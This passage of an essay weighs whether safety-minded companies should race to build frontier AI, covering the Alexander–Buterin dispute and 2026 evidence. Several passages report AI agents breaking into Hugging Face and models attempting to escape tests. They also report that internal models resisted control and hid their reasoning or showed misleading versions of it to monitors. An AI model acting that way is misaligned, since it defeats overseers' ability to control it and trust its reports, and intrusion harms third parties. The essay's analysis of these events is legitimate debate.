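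Finally, staying out may achieve little if others carry on. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that removing any one company would slow AI development by less than 10 percent. He thought even that was too high in practice, because the company's researchers would probably take jobs with its competitors and its cloud providers would rent their chips to someone else, so the leading project might speed up. If the most careful company left, it would also lose its influence over the law. He would rather it stayed in business, lobbied for a coordinated slowdown and developed ways to verify one.

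### Reasons to stay out

Each new competitor can speed up the race by attracting investors, training engineers who may later work elsewhere, and releasing products that give rivals a reason to release theirs sooner. Founders who hoped to make AI safer have started several such companies, though at most one company can be right in believing it is the most careful. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's power over AI. Some of its senior staff later left to found Anthropic. Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023 and also presented it as a safer alternative.

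The company may also never use its lead for safety work. When it reaches a dangerous capability, its rivals will be close behind, its investors will want a return, and its executives will have strong incentives to believe that the system is safe enough. OpenAI did not keep its promise of compute for its Superalignment team, which shows that a company may break such a pledge once it needs the same chips for its products.

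Much depends on whether a careful company uses its lead for safety research, as an invented example shows. Suppose a careless company with no careful competitor would release a dangerous system in 40 months. A careful company enters and speeds up the race, so the careless one will now finish in 36 months. The careful company has an even chance of finishing first, in 33 months, which would give it a three-month lead. Safety research goes at a steady pace until a system is finished, then four times as fast for anyone who can use that system.

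| What happens | Safety work done before release, in months at the normal pace |
|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 40 |
| It enters and finishes second | 36 |
| It enters, finishes first and releases at once | 33 |
| It enters, finishes first and spends its lead on safety | 45 |

Entry would break even on average only if the company spent its lead about 92 percent of the times it finished first. That figure assumes the company quickens the race by four months, about the most that Alexander's 10 percent allows. The required share falls to 42 percent if the company quickens the race by only one month, and to 25 percent if it has no effect on the pace. People who agree about a company's character can therefore disagree about whether it should exist if they differ on how much it speeds up everyone else. The example ignores any influence the company has on laws and on rivals' safeguards,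 which could justify entry at lower percentages.

### Alexander and Buterin

These arguments became a public dispute in November 2026, after Alexander published *Against SURA*. He uses SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that a careful company must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it, and that its employees should quit even if they work on safety. The view also holds that a country such as the United States should restrict AI even if China does not. Alexander objects that its supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

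Alexander would prefer an international agreement to slow AI down, which he calls Plan A, and he wants people to work for it. But he thinks it will probably fail, and that much of humanity's chance of survival would then depend on Plan C, in which careful companies gain a lead and use it for safety. In July he described the typical version of Plan C as a lead of one to six months, spent on alignment research that is useful but "rushed and inadequate". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks that getting only the careful companies to stop would largely destroy Plan C and also make Plan A less likely.

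Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, replied on November 28 in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He accepts that Plan C makes perfect sense to the people carrying it out, but objects that in practice it amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic call for America to race. In both, people decide that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good side, and conclude that they should build it first.

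Buterin bases his objection on an essay that Alexander himself wrote in the 2010s. Alexander argued that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. He concluded that people should prefer debate even when they feel sure of their cause. Buterin considers Plan C the opposite of this ideal. In many conflicts both sides sincerely believe they are right, so a rule that lets each side do whatever it takes to win leads to ruin. He says he has only medium confidence in all of this.

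Buterin, who has long worried about concentrated power, does not want safety to depend on one laboratory's decisive lead (EconoTimes, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, 2026). He also thinks Plan C could make safety-minded companies distrust one another (EconoTimes, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, 2026). His alternatives include spreading defensive tools more widely, splitting up model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) and giving more people access to open-weight AI.

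Alexander answered that he too favours bargains that leave everyone better off. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his order of preference, which begins with a pause that all governments and companies accept, then one among the most careful companies. He concedes that the careful companies might not agree to one. But if bargaining fails, he does not think people should press the better side to surrender. For example, he would not use the evil of war as a reason to ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

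Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the harm the better side would do. He imagines drug cartels arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, would reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Pace's comparison is closer in one respect, because a careful company might itself cause the catastrophe it fears. Nuclear weapons may deter an enemy from attacking, but a lead in AI doesn't by itself stop a rival from building a dangerous model. But Alexander is right that the other companies will still be there if the careful one leaves. Buterin's objection that anyone can reason this way means that outsiders can't rely on a company's word and need some way to check, such as evaluators who work inside it. The reasoning may still be right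 for a company that really is more careful.

Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A will probably fail, but he expects that moderate pressure on companies to stop would help both plans. Resigning publicly is a smaller step than closing a company. A researcher who resigns this way may raise the alarm without making her employer lose its lead, though she gives up any safety work she would have done there.

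### What has happened so far

Several observations would help to separate the two views:

| Subject | Would support building | Would support staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Findings that needed a careful company's own frontier model | Findings that needed only small models or outside access |
| Leads | A leader gives up time before anything goes wrong | Leaders keep racing, or stop only after an accident |
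| Rivals | They copy safeguards | They respond by speeding up |
| Law | Careful companies help to win binding rules | Years of lobbying bring none |

The evidence is mixed on whether building frontier AI helps safety research. One training method worked on two open-weight models but failed on Claude Sonnet 4, and researchers could discover the failure only because they had access to Anthropic's training system. But Anthropic's larger August study mostly used small open-weight models, and METR and Redwood have investigated incidents at the leading companies without training frontier models themselves. So some safety research needs access to a frontier model, but the researchers don't have to work for the company that built it. A law that guaranteed outsiders such access would remove one of the main reasons for a safety-minded group to build its own frontier model.

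In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) judged in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another. A lead that short may be enough for the shorter versions of Plan C, but it leaves little time for research that turns out harder than expected.

Companies did give up some time in the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had halted some training, for several weeks, because of two incidents that had come to light in July, including the misconduct in AISI's test. Nolan reports that Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape a test. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security since April.

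These pauses show that companies will accept some delay, but they are weak evidence that a leading company would give up its lead. Both companies stopped only after their agents did something alarming, and at around the same time, so neither can have lost much ground to the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

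The head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders and the early warning that the US government received about the cryptographic weaknesses are better examples of companies using a lead. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *AI #197* that some such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. But in both examples, the companies had built the models that created the danger.

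The attack on Hugging Face shows a difficulty with Plan C. One of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A company that pauses just before releasing a dangerous system still has that system on its computers, and its researchers have to run it to study it. A lead is therefore useful only if the company can contain the system during the pause.

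*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources, reports that many people at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources said that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

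Mills also found employees who feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. The employees are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many staff agree with them. People who talk to reporters may well be more worried than their colleagues, but these employees have seen unreleased models that outside critics haven't. Supporters of the race to the top can say that such people should be the ones working on the most dangerous systems, but the employees' doubts count against any plan that assumes a careful company can control what it builds.

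There is some evidence that rivals copy each other's safeguards. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and by November OpenAI had what *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Both companies have also built tools that monitor their agents and can stop them automatically, though this is less clearly copying, since each company was responding to its own incidents. OpenAI paused training before Anthropic did, so Anthropic may have been following its rival in that case.

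Copying safeguards has not stopped the companies from racing. The same November newsletter covers new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Efforts to pass AI laws have also had mixed results. Anthropic has argued for regulation since at least 2023, and in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California bill on frontier developers that became law later that month. But bills in Congress have largely stalled.

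Judging the strategy as a whole requires knowing how the race would have gone without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or helped it advance faster. OpenAI might never have admitted evaluators if a competitor hadn't done so first. But officials might have regulated AI sooner if no company had reassured them that it was building carefully. Alexander's estimate of less than 10 percent concerns what would happen if a company left now, so even if it is right, it doesn't measure how much Anthropic has sped up AI since its founding. The successes of Anthropic's safety research don't settle the question either, because they have to be weighed against that acceleration, which nobody has measured.

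A limited pause could reveal more about how rivals behave. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of AISI, proposes that one company stop its frontier training on terms it sets itself, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others do not follow. He thinks Alexander attacked a weaker proposal, in which the company stops for good. Under Irving's version, the company would keep its staff, its customers and most of its influence.

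Alexander wants companies to promise to stop if all their competitors do. Irving doubts that such a promise is always easier to obtain than an actual pause, because a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. His own proposal, that a company with a lead pause first, has a similar problem, since the company must judge whether anyone has followed it before deciding to resume. But a company with a three-month lead could pause for two months and probably still be ahead, and it could ask evaluators working inside its rivals to report whether those companies had slowed down.
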